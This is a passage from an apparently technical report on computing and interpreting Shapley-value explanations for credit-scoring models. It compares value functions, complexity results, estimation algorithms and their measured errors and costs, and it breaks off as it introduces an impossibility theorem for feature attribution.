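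They also found that conditional values break down when data are sparse. If an applicant's exact income, age and loan amount each occur nowhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the record. The first feature in each order gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same value, whatever the model computes. Counting records with similar values as matches helps, but the results depend on how similar the values have to be.

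Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the values in the conditional column in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. All four models make the same prediction for every real applicant, and they consider it an advantage that such models get the same explanation. The marginal values differ between the models only because they depend on predictions for late payers with low debt. No such applicants occur in the data, so training did not constrain those predictions.

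Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional explanations on 10,000 artificial records of 20 features. In 1% of the records, the first five features broke the usual pattern, making those records outliers. A detector identified the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two thirds of the time with the most noise, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal calculation had created outliers by combining parts of normal records that did not fit together.

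Their other experiment reverses the auditor's problem. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the records, but its marginal value for sex fell to zero. Its conditional values hardly changed. The zero is correct in that the network no longer responds to the sex field, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that predictions no longer differ between men and women, because the network could still use other features that correlate with sex.

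So each version answers a question that the other gets wrong. Marginal values describe how the model responds to its inputs, including inputs that never occur together. A lender who worries that late payments and debt might stop occurring together needs marginal values. Conditional values describe how much each fact reveals about the prediction. In a further test by Frye and colleagues, on survey data about drug use, conditional values closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature and retraining the model, which the team measured by training 1,024 models. This result supports conditional values as a description of the data more than as a description of one particular model, which is what SHAP is supposed to explain. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that unrealistic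 inputs are a problem for studying how a model behaves on realistic data, but can be the correct choice for studying its sensitivity outside the data.

Most users get marginal values by default because the popular SHAP algorithms typically compute them. Conditional values require an estimate of how the unknown features are distributed for every possible coalition. Frye and colleagues train a second model to make this estimate, so their explanation of a black-box model depends on another black-box model.

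Other proposals account for cause and effect. Suppose late payments cause high debt, through fees and penalty interest, and that this is why the two always agree. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses this relationship when it sets a feature, so giving an applicant a late payment also gives them high debt, but not the reverse. Late payment then gets 27.5 points and high debt gets 2.5. *Asymmetric Shapley values* drops the symmetry axiom and counts only orders in which causes come before effects. With the conditional version, this gives late payment all 30 points. There are now four different answers for the same model and applicant, and the last two also depend on a causal claim that the lender would have to defend.

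Some value functions compromise between the interventional and conditional approaches. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) evaluates the model only in the region where data lie. In a simulation with a feature that the model ignored, its values depended much less on correlation than conditional ones did. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) combines the prediction with how common the record is, and guarantees a value of zero only for a feature that affects neither. Sarpong and Commey conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report the value function along with the values. A bank that files SHAP values without reporting the value function omits a choice that can change which feature ranks first.

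### Counting the coalitions

Once the value function is fixed, somebody has to compute it. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so d features have 2^d coalitions. If a single prediction takes a millisecond, the times for explaining one applicant are:

| Features | Coalitions | One prediction per coalition | With 100 background records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 1.7 minutes |
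| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days | 3.4 years |

The last column is for the marginal version, which averages over the background data for every coalition. Going through the orders one by one would take far longer, since 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more features in the same time. The Lending Club data that Schwartz and colleagues used have 87 features, which makes about 1.5 × 10²⁶ coalitions.

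These figures assume that the analyst can only feed records into the model and read its predictions. Exact computation can be easy when the analyst knows the model's form. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. With the loan formula 2.5 + 35L + 25D, and half of applicants having each problem, an applicant with both gets 35 × (1 − 0.5) = 17.5 points for late payment and 12.5 for debt. In an additive model with curves, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve for this applicant minus the curve's average height. Because Shapley values are linear, pair terms can be calculated separately and added, so an EBM with 30 curves and ten pairs needs 30 lookups and ten small calculations with four coalitions each, instead of a billion coalitions.

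### Which models have a shortcut

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Going through all coalitions takes exponential time, because each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) found that when features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing its average prediction. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the values add up to the prediction minus the average. Anyone who has the values and the prediction can therefore work out the average.

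In the other direction, an analyst can use average predictions to compute Shapley values. The weights in Shapley's formula depend only on coalition size, so the analyst needs only the total of v over all coalitions of each size. In the original loan example with independent features, these totals are 32.5 for no features, 50 + 45 = 95 for one, and 70 for two. The analyst can recover them without computing v for each coalition, by changing how common the applicant's characteristics are. If the share of applicants with each problem rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the average prediction becomes 49.375, and four times that is 197.5 = 32.5 + 95 + 70. If the share rises to 7/8, sixteen times the new average is 947.5 = 32.5 + 3 × 95 + 9 × 70. Together with the original average of 32.5, these two equations determine the three totals. To get the value of late payment, the analyst does this for two versions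 of the model, one with late payment fixed at yes and one with it fixed at no. With 30 yes/no features, that takes 60 averages per feature.

The method is fast if the average predictions can be computed quickly. For a linear model, the average prediction is the prediction for the average inputs. For a decision tree, it is the sum of the leaves' predictions, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. For a forest or boosted trees that add up their outputs, it is the sum or average of the individual trees' average predictions. Computing Shapley values is therefore tractable for all of these models when the features are independent.

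### Why logistic regression is hard

Computing Shapley values is #P-hard even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. This follows from Van den Broeck and colleagues' proof that computing the model's average predicted probability is #P-hard, even if every combination of features is equally common.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle, when any proposed solution is quick to check. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives two standard examples: counting the ways to make a logical formula true, and counting the ways to colour a network with three colours so that no neighbours match. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Nearly all experts believe no such algorithm exists. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*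 (2025) describes #P as significantly harder than the class NP, where the task is only to decide whether a solution exists.

The proof for logistic regression starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2 and 3, the numbers become the weights of three yes/no features. Multiplying the weights by a huge constant turns the model's S-shaped curve almost into a step, so the model outputs 1 when the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. With the threshold just below 3, five of the eight feature combinations pass, and the average prediction is 5/8. With the threshold just above 3, it is 3/8. The difference of 2/8 shows that two combinations add up to exactly 3. These are 3 alone and 1 with 2, the two halves of one equal split. An algorithm that computed such averages quickly could therefore quickly count the equal splits of any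 list, which is a #P-hard problem.

This result is a limited concern for a bank. It concerns exact values in the worst case as the number of features grows, and a logistic regression with ten features has only 1,024 coalitions. It also applies only to the predicted probability. On the scale of log-odds, before the S-shaped curve is applied, the same model is linear and each Shapley value takes one multiplication. Boosted trees that predict a yes/no outcome also avoid the problem on this scale, because their raw score is a sum of trees. The drawback is that the explanation is then in log-odds, which few applicants or loan officers think in. The explanation also starts from a different baseline, since the average log-odds in the loan table corresponds to a risk of 29%, while the average risk is 32.5%.

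### Readable rules can be hard to explain exactly

Arenas and colleagues studied which yes/no classifiers allow Shapley values to be computed efficiently when features are independent. Decision trees do, and so does a much larger family of logical circuits. In these circuits, alternatives joined by "or" are never both true, so their probabilities add, and conditions joined by "and" involve different features, so their probabilities multiply.

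Without the first property, the problem becomes #P-hard. This is the case for rule lists such as "reject if the applicant has a late payment and high debt, or has high debt and no job". Both rules can apply to the same person, so adding their probabilities counts some people twice, and with many overlapping rules there is no known quick way to correct for this. Such a list is easy to read and check, so a readable model can still lack a fast method for exact Shapley values, although someone who can read the rules has less need for the values.

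Arenas and colleagues also proved, under widely held assumptions, that no fast randomized algorithm can always get within a chosen percentage of the true value for such rules, even if each rule has at most two conditions. Nor can a fast algorithm always determine which of two features has the larger value. The first result has limited practical importance, because a 50% error in a value of 0.001 points is too small to matter. Sampling methods can still keep the error below a fixed number of points, and most SHAP software relies on them when no shortcut exists. But the second result is a reason to distrust rankings of features whose values are close.

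### Dependence, votes and decisions

The shortcuts for trees and linear formulas assumed independent features. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that if the distribution is instead a table of past records, computing conditional values is #P-hard even for a model that just repeats one of its inputs. One pass through the table still gives the average prediction, so the earlier equivalence between the two problems no longer holds. So no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact conditional values for trees on such data, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, which experts doubt.

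Marginal values are easier to compute exactly. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that they are tractable for linear regression, single trees and sums of trees when the background is a table of records. They proved the same when the background is a hidden Markov model, which belongs to a much richer family of distributions that allows dependence between features. For these models, the disputed choice between marginal and conditional values for dependent features also determines whether exact computation is feasible.

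If the trees vote and the majority decides, however, even computing Shapley values against a single reference record is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Marzouk and colleagues proved this by turning a logical puzzle with m conditions into a forest. For each condition, they build a tree that votes yes if the condition holds and an extra switch feature is on. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote no. A yes majority needs all m condition trees, so the switch matters only if some combination of features satisfies all the conditions at once. Its Shapley value is positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero otherwise, so even deciding whether a feature has any influence in such a forest is as hard as solving the puzzle. Marzouk and colleagues also proved hardness results for several kinds of neural network.

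Bassan and colleagues found the same divide between scores and decisions in additive models, assuming independent features. When each feature has a limited set of possible values, the Shapley values of the score are tractable for any additive model. Computing them for the yes/no decision is #P-hard, although the decision only checks whether the score passes a threshold. Rounding the weights makes them tractable, because the analyst can then tabulate how often each total occurs, one feature at a time. With continuous features, even the Shapley values of an EBM's score become hard to compute in their analysis, while those of GAMs with smooth curves stay easy. The EBM result should rarely affect users, because an EBM's lookup tables have a limited number of entries.

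There is no comparable shortcut for neural networks, so recent work looks for partial solutions. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* studies models for which the computation can be split efficiently across many processors. Because exact values are #P-hard to compute, *Verified SHAP* instead computes bounds that provably contain them, so users know how far off an explanation could be.

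## Estimating Shapley values: algorithms and measured cost

When there is no shortcut for computing a model's Shapley values, software estimates them from a sample of coalitions, usually a few hundred to a few thousand. For each coalition, it computes v, the prediction when only that coalition's features are known. The algorithms differ in how they pick the coalitions and how they turn the results into one number per feature. Trees do have a shortcut, so explaining boosted trees takes far less computation than explaining neural networks.

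### Permutation sampling

The simplest method follows the definition of the Shapley value:

1. Start from the average prediction and put the features in a random order.
2. Reveal the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes v.
3. Repeat with new random orders, and average the changes for each feature.

For the loan applicant with a late payment and high debt, the late payment adds 17.5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second. Either way, a single order misses the Shapley value of 21.25 by 3.75 points. After n orders the typical error is 3.75/√n, or 0.375 points for 100 orders and 0.19 for 400. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, regardless of the number of features. The analyst can also compute an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of a feature's recorded changes by √n.

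### KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP itself, turns the problem into a regression. It approximates v with an additive formula that has one number φⱼ per feature, and picks the numbers that minimize

sum over sampled coalitions S of w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of φⱼ for the features j in S) ]²

under the condition that all the numbers add up to the prediction minus the average. The weight w(S) is 1 / [ |S| (d − |S|) N ], where d is the number of features and N is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The method rests on a theorem from 1988. If the regression includes every coalition, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

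For the loan applicant, late payment alone raises v by 17.5 points and high debt alone raises it by 12.5. The formula would fit perfectly with those two numbers, but they add up to 30 and the condition requires 37.5. The regression splits the missing 7.5 points equally, which gives 21.25 and 16.25.

The fit is only approximate when it uses a sample of coalitions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, show that the error from sampling m coalitions shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as in permutation sampling. Their result is for a version of Shapley values that measures each feature's contribution to a model's accuracy over a whole population, but the regression is the same. The regression can therefore improve on permutation sampling only by having a smaller error at a given m.

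Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter published in 2025, fits the same regression as KernelSHAP but uses a better sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP usually draws coalitions in proportion to their weights. With 20 features, it draws coalitions of one feature about five times as often as coalitions of ten. Leverage SHAP draws every coalition size equally often because this matches the coalitions' leverage scores, which measure how strongly each coalition can influence the fit. It never draws the same coalition twice, and it pairs each coalition with its complement, the coalition of all other features.

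*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that both methods are consistent, meaning that their estimates approach the exact values as the sample approaches all 2^d coalitions. A lender can't determine from consistency alone how large the error is after sampling 2,000 of a billion coalitions, so measurements matter more in practice.

### OddSHAP: why half of the value function is enough

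Researchers had known for years that pairing coalitions with their complements reduces the error, but had no general explanation. Fumagalli and colleagues supply one. They split the value function into two parts:

odd part of v(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

even part of v(S) = [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ] / 2

In Shapley's formula for a given feature, every coalition that contains the feature has a positive weight. Its complement, which doesn't contain the feature, has a negative weight of the same size. The even part of the value function is the same for both, so it cancels, and only the odd part affects the Shapley value.

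The loan applicant has two such pairs. In the first, v is 70 with both features known and 32.5 with neither known, a difference of 37.5 points. In the second, v is 50 with only the late payment known and 45 with only the debt known, a difference of 5. The Shapley value for late payment is half of 37.5 + 5, or 21.25, and the value for debt is half of 37.5 − 5, or 16.25. Raising v by 10 points for both single-feature coalitions would change neither Shapley value.

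Fumagalli and colleagues use this in an algorithm called OddSHAP:

1. Draw coalitions in complementary pairs and compute v for each.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict v from which features a coalition contains, and use them to find the most important interactions.
3. Fit a regression with one term per feature plus the selected interactions, and read the Shapley values off its coefficients.

The regression needs only interactions among odd numbers of features. OddSHAP represents an interaction by a term that is +1 if the coalition contains an even number of the interacting features and −1 if it contains an odd number. For two interacting features, a coalition and its complement always get the same sign, so the term belongs to the even part and can be left out. With 30 features, this removes 435 candidate terms for pairs and 27,405 for groups of four. A pair interaction like the one in the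 loan table still affects the Shapley values, but through the single-feature terms.

It also follows that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives exact Shapley values if the value function has no interactions among more than two features and the sample is large enough to determine the coefficients. Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved this special case in 2025. It covers the score of an EBM with pair terms, though EBMs already have a shortcut for computing Shapley values.

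By default, OddSHAP includes one regression term for every ten coalitions. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees it fitted in step 2. The regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coalitions, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the sample is large.

### ShapleyOG: choosing coalitions along the way

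All of these methods fix their sampling scheme in advance and treat the features alike. If two features out of 60 drive a prediction, most of their sampling effort still goes to the other 58. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adaptive method based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for untried coalitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model assumes that similar coalitions have similar values, and it learns from the data how much each feature matters to that similarity.

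The algorithm begins with the empty coalition, each single-feature coalition, and the complements of all these. It then scores 10,240 candidate coalitions by how much information each should add about the Shapley values, computes v for the best candidate and its complement, updates the scores, and repeats. Like OddSHAP, it models only the odd part. It reports an estimate and an uncertainty for each Shapley value, though the uncertainty is only as reliable as the Gaussian process's assumptions.

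ShaplEIG, an earlier version of ShapleyOG, refitted the Gaussian process after every step and took up to 23 hours for 2,048 coalitions. ShapleyOG refits only when the number of coalitions reaches a power of two. This and other speedups cut the time on a dataset with 101 features from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across 15 tests, ShapleyOG was about as accurate as ShaplEIG.

### How large the errors are

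Rundel and colleagues compared seven estimators on models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. The table gives results for two of the datasets: German credit records (20 features, with the foundation model TabPFN-3) and company bankruptcies (64 features, with boosted trees). The error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all features, as a percentage of the square root of the sum of squared exact values. For example, if an estimate for the loan applicant gave 20 and 17.5 points instead of the exact 21.25 and 16.25, its error would be 6.6%.

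| Estimator | Credit, 256 coalitions | Credit, 1,024 | Credit, 4,096 | Bankruptcy, 256 | Bankruptcy, 1,024 | Bankruptcy, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 15% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 31% | 16% | 7.7% |
| KernelSHAP | 13% | 5.9% | 2.7% | 71% | 32% | 15% |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 14% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| OddSHAP | 5.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 21% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| ShapleyOG | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

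(These are geometric means over 30 explained predictions.)

The error of permutation sampling roughly halves each time the number of coalitions quadruples, as theory predicts. At that rate, it would need about 50,000 coalitions on the bankruptcy data to match the error ShapleyOG reaches with 1,024.

KernelSHAP is less accurate than permutation sampling on the bankruptcy data, partly because Rundel and colleagues ran it without pairing. At 256 coalitions, its error is so large that the explanation is nearly worthless. Leverage SHAP solves the same regression with a better sample of coalitions and cuts the error by a factor of five or six. A bank that reports only that it used KernelSHAP therefore reveals little about the accuracy of its explanations, which also depends on the number of coalitions and the sampling scheme.

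Across the 14 tests with results at every budget, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at each budget. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the coalitions. Other methods were more accurate on some tests with at most 20 features, mainly when the sample was large.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight models with about 100 coalitions per feature. Its average rank was 1.5, ahead of RegressionMSR at 2.6 and Leverage SHAP at 3.3. RegressionMSR, from 2025, fits boosted trees to the coalition values and then corrects for what the trees miss. On cancer records with 30 features, OddSHAP's squared error was about an eighth of Leverage SHAP's and a 26th of permutation sampling's. Another method, which assumes no interactions among five or more features, did even better on those records, but it did much worse on an image model and a language model, where such interactions are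 common.

The rankings are not independent, because Witter is an author of Leverage SHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, and Fumagalli is an author of the last two. Still, the researchers measured errors against exact values, and the gap between the newer methods and plain KernelSHAP is too wide for the choice of tests to explain easily.

### When the estimator itself takes longer than the model

Each of these coalitions may take a microsecond or a minute to evaluate, depending on the model. ShapleyOG also needs time to decide what to evaluate next. For the 64 features of the bankruptcy data, that overhead averages 70 seconds for 2,048 coalitions on four processor threads:

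| Time per coalition | Time spent on the model | ShapleyOG's overhead | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 20 seconds | 70 seconds | 77% |
| 0.1 seconds | 3.4 minutes | 70 seconds | 25% |
| 1 second | 34 minutes | 70 seconds | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 5.7 hours | 70 seconds | 0.3% |

At 0.01 seconds per coalition, it is better to evaluate more coalitions and choose them less carefully. ShapleyOG takes about 39 seconds to evaluate 1,024 coalitions on these data and has an error of 2.2%. In 41 seconds, not counting its own overhead, OddSHAP can evaluate 4,096 coalitions and reduce the error to 1.5%. At 0.1 seconds per coalition, ShapleyOG reaches the same 2.2% in a little over two minutes, while OddSHAP needs at least 3.4 minutes to reach 2.5%. Rundel and colleagues found that, averaged over their tests, ShapleyOG gave the lowest error for a given total time when each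 coalition took 0.1 seconds or more.

The overhead grows faster than the number of coalitions sampled. With 8,192 coalitions, it reaches 6 minutes for 16 features and 14 minutes for 64. These comparisons also assume the model evaluates one coalition at a time. Fumagalli and colleagues note that running evaluations in parallel can spread the work, which favours methods with little overhead of their own.

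### TreeSHAP

An algorithm can compute Shapley values for a decision tree without sampling. The tree's prediction is a sum over its leaves, so by linearity the algorithm can compute the Shapley values for each leaf separately and add them up. One of the loan tree's four leaves is for applicants with both problems, and it has a value of 70. If neither feature is known, a quarter of applicants reach this leaf, so it contributes 17.5 to v. Knowing only that the applicant has a late payment, or only that they have high debt, doubles the contribution to 35. Knowing both raises it to 70.

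Within a leaf, then, each known feature multiplies the contribution by a fixed factor γ, here 2 for both features. (If the applicant's value rules the leaf out, the factor is 0.) This removes the exponential sum, because Shapley's formula needs only the total over all coalitions of each size. As *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains, these totals are the coefficients of a polynomial:

(1 + γ₁y)(1 + γ₂y)(1 + γ₃y)… = 1 + (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)y + (γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₃ + γ₂γ₃ + …)y² + …

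The coefficient of y is the total for single features, the coefficient of y² is the total for pairs, and so on. To value one feature on a path with 20 features, an algorithm multiplies out the factors of the other 19. That takes fewer than 200 multiplications, whereas those 19 features have 524,288 coalitions. Features that don't appear on the path get zero for that leaf. Adding the values from the loan tree's four leaves gives 26.25 + 3.75 − 7.5 − 1.25 = 21.25 for late payment, as before.

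TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm, takes time proportional to T × L × D² per prediction, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the maximum depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 400,000 elementary steps, regardless of how many columns the table has.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports timings for five very large tree ensembles trained to classify text. TreeSHAP took 27 milliseconds per prediction on an ensemble with 51,000 leaves and a maximum depth of 20. It took 341 milliseconds on one with only 24,000 leaves but a maximum depth of 100, and 1.7 seconds on the slowest, which had 181,000 leaves and the same maximum depth. At these speeds, a million explanations would take between 8 hours and 20 days on the same hardware. Lenders' trees are usually much shallower, so explaining their predictions should take less time.

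A faster variant, Linear TreeSHAP, reduces the dependence on depth from D² to D but suffers from rounding errors. *QuadraSHAP* tested whether its values add up to the prediction minus the average, as Shapley values must. The error was less than a trillionth with 10 leaves but about 10 with 10,000 leaves, which made the values useless. The algorithms in *QuadraSHAP* and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) avoid the coefficients. They use the fact that a Shapley value is also the feature's average contribution when every other feature is known with probability τ, averaged over all τ between 0 and 1. For each leaf, this is the area under a smooth curve, which a computer can calculate accurately from a few points.

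### Two kinds of TreeSHAP with different answers

Sarpong and Commey distinguish two variants of TreeSHAP by their value functions. The interventional variant gives marginal values. The path-dependent variant needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way.

Those shares depend on the order of the questions. Suppose that late payments and high debt nearly always occur together, half of applicants have both, and a tree reproduces the four risks exactly. For an applicant with both problems, the values are approximately:

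| | Late payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on late payment first | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on debt first | 5 | 25 |
| Interventional, either tree | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The two trees make identical predictions for every possible applicant, but the path-dependent variant ranks a different feature first for each tree. TreeSHAP's exactness does not prevent this, because each variant is exact only for its own value function. If a lender uses path-dependent values, refitting the model could change its explanations even if no prediction changed.

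Interventional values take more computation. The obvious method repeats the calculation for every background record, so 100 records take 100 times as long as one. The WOODELF algorithm avoids this repetition, but its running time grows exponentially with tree depth D. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) reduces the growth from 3^D × D to 2^D × D². On a large transaction dataset, it was 33 times faster than its predecessor at depth 12 and 162 times faster at depth 15. It also ran at depths 18 and 21, where earlier methods ran out of memory.

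### Paying once, during training

FastSHAP, which dates from 2022, trains a neural network to produce Shapley values directly. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, describe how it works. Each training step picks a random record x and a random coalition S, drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, and adjusts the network to reduce

[ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of the network's values for the features in S) ]²

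Training the network fits KernelSHAP's regression to all records together instead of one at a time, so it doesn't require correct Shapley values. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the network, so the time it takes doesn't depend on the original model's speed.

Sun and colleagues use the same idea to value training records instead of features, so their speed measurements don't apply to feature explanations. If training the network takes 200 million calls to the original model and a separate estimate takes 200,000 calls per prediction, the network saves calls only after 1,000 explanations.

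However, the error for any particular applicant is unknown, and it may be largest for unusual applicants, who are rare in the training data. A lender could check by running a slower estimator on a few hundred cases. The lender also has to retrain the explainer whenever the model changes. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* mentions another way to do computation in advance, which is to train boosted trees to imitate the black box and apply TreeSHAP to them. The values then describe the black box only as well as the trees imitate it.

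### A budget for an ordinary black box

With marginal values, evaluating each coalition requires one model call for every background record. A typical set-up of 2,000 coalitions and 100 background records therefore takes 200,000 model calls to explain one prediction, and 200 billion to explain a million predictions.

If a small neural network can score a million rows per second, one explanation takes 0.2 seconds and a million take a little over two days. If scoring each row takes a millisecond, one explanation takes more than three minutes and a million take over six years.

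Cutting the background data to save money adds error, because those records are a sample too. In the loan example, the late payment is worth 35 points when the background record has neither problem, 50 when it has only high debt, and 0 when it also has a late payment. With 100 random background records, the average of these values has a typical error of 2.2 points, even if the analyst evaluates every coalition. This is about six times the error from using only 100 random orders. The error formula of Li and colleagues also has separate parts for the sampled coalitions and the sampled data, so more coalitions cannot make up for too few records.

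Drawing a new background record for each random order is better for an analyst who wants values relative to the whole population. With 20 features, 200,000 calls are enough for 10,000 orders and up to 10,000 different background records. A bank that has to reproduce its explanations years later may still prefer to store a fixed set of 100 records, but its values are then relative to those 100 people.

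With only ten features, the analyst can evaluate every coalition, and the background data are the only source of sampling error.

### Tabular foundation models

Foundation models such as TabPFN-3 have no tree structure to exploit, and every prediction requires a pass through a large network with the training table as input. Rundel and colleagues reduced the computation by marking features outside a coalition as missing. TabPFN accepts missing values, so each coalition takes one pass and needs no background data. This introduces another value function, because the result depends on how the network has learned to handle missing entries.

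On the German credit data, 1,024 coalitions gave an error of about 2%. If a pass takes a tenth of a second, that many coalitions take just under two minutes per applicant, compared with 29 hours for all 1,048,576. A million applicants would take more than three years on one machine. Averaging over 100 background records instead would take nearly three hours per applicant. These models can predict many rows in one pass, so entering many altered copies of the applicant as rows of the same table should reduce the time.

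This saving disappears if the analyst also deletes the unknown features from the training table, since the table then differs for every coalition. Rundel and colleagues did this for one dataset, on forest fires, with 13 features, and the estimates were much worse. With 1,024 coalitions, the best method had an error of 13% and permutation sampling had an error of 44%. With 13 features, it makes more sense to evaluate all 8,192 coalitions, which would take about 14 minutes at a tenth of a second each.

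### Language models

With text, the analyst also has to decide what counts as a feature. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, start with single words. They used a classifier to predict which industry the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" describes. The probability of "technology" was 0.56 for the full sentence, 0.82 without "lending", 0.05 without "AI" and 0.24 without either. These four model calls give "AI" a Shapley value of about 0.55 and "lending" about −0.22.

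A long document has thousands of words, so this approach doesn't scale. Chen and Guo's main experiment uses the risk section of American public companies' annual reports. These sections average 13.5 pages, but companies organize them under about five headings, such as operational or legal risks. Chen and Guo treat all the text under a heading as one feature, so a section with five headings has only 2⁵ = 32 coalitions. For each coalition, they send the text under its headings to ChatGPT-5.2 and ask for a risk score from 0 to 10. To explain how a company's risk has changed, they use the previous year's text for the missing headings instead of leaving them out.

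Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Chen and Guo repeat the whole calculation 30 times and report the average with a 95% confidence interval. A typical report therefore takes 960 calls. If each call cost 5 cents, explaining one report would cost $48 and explaining 500 would cost $24,000. This is feasible for an investor who follows a few companies, but expensive for a bank that wants to check every document routinely.

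Using only a few headings saves calls but loses detail. The values can show that legal risks account for 3 of the 7 points in a company's score, but not which lawsuit is responsible. Each further split doubles the number of calls. Ten headings would take 30,720 calls and twenty would take over 31 million, at which point the analyst would have to sample coalitions. The confidence interval covers only the variation in the model's answers, not the effect of choosing a different baseline or drawing the boundaries between features differently.

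### What is affordable for which model

Tabular foundation models lead the accuracy benchmarks but are among the most computationally demanding to explain, while EBMs are among the least. A lender comparing the two should consider this difference in computation along with the difference in accuracy.

| Model | How to get Shapley values | Cost of one explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, GAM or EBM | Directly from the weights or curves | A few dozen simple steps | Cheap |
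| Boosted trees | TreeSHAP | Milliseconds, or up to about 2 seconds for huge ensembles | Cheap |
| Small neural network | OddSHAP or Leverage SHAP | About 200,000 fast model calls | Affordable with error bars |
| Tabular foundation model | OddSHAP or ShapleyOG | About 2 minutes at 0.1 seconds per coalition | Affordable with error bars for single cases, impractical for millions |
| Language model, about five passages | All coalitions, repeated | About 1,000 slow model calls | Affordable with error bars |
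| Language model, every sentence of a long document | Sampled coalitions | Many thousands of slow model calls | Impractical |

The verdicts for linear models, GAMs, EBMs and trees apply to the model's score, such as the log-odds of default. For the other models, an error of 2% is small enough for an analyst to identify the main features, but it can still swap the ranks of two features with similar Shapley values. An analyst who reports a ranking should therefore check that the error bars don't overlap.

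## Theory: what feature attributions cannot establish

Most people who read Shapley values want to know how the prediction would change if a feature changed. A refused loan applicant wants to know what to do before reapplying, and an auditor wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore. Even if the values are exact, a positive value does not necessarily mean that more of the feature raises the risk, and a value near zero does not necessarily mean that the feature has no effect, although readers tend to assume both.

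### Same attribution, opposite effects

The sign of a Shapley value can mislead even in a linear model. Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk, in percent, as 10 plus half their debt in thousands, and the average debt is 30 thousand. An applicant who owes 20 thousand gets a Shapley value of −5 for debt, although more debt means more risk. A reader who knows that the model is linear can recover the true slope of 0.5 by dividing −5 by −10, the difference between the applicant's debt and the average.

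No such correction exists for curves. Suppose that applicants owe 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, that these amounts are equally common, and that the risk depends on nothing else. The Shapley value of debt is then the applicant's risk minus the average risk. Four models might predict these risks:

| Model | Owes 10 | Owes 20 | Owes 30 | Owes 40 | Owes 50 | Average | Shapley value at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
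| A | 30 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 25 | −5 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 25 | −5 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 15 | +5 |

For an applicant who owes 30, a little more debt raises the risk in model A, lowers it in B and has no effect in C, but the Shapley value is −5 in all three. Model D behaves exactly like A for debts between 20 and 40, yet its Shapley value has the opposite sign.

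### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

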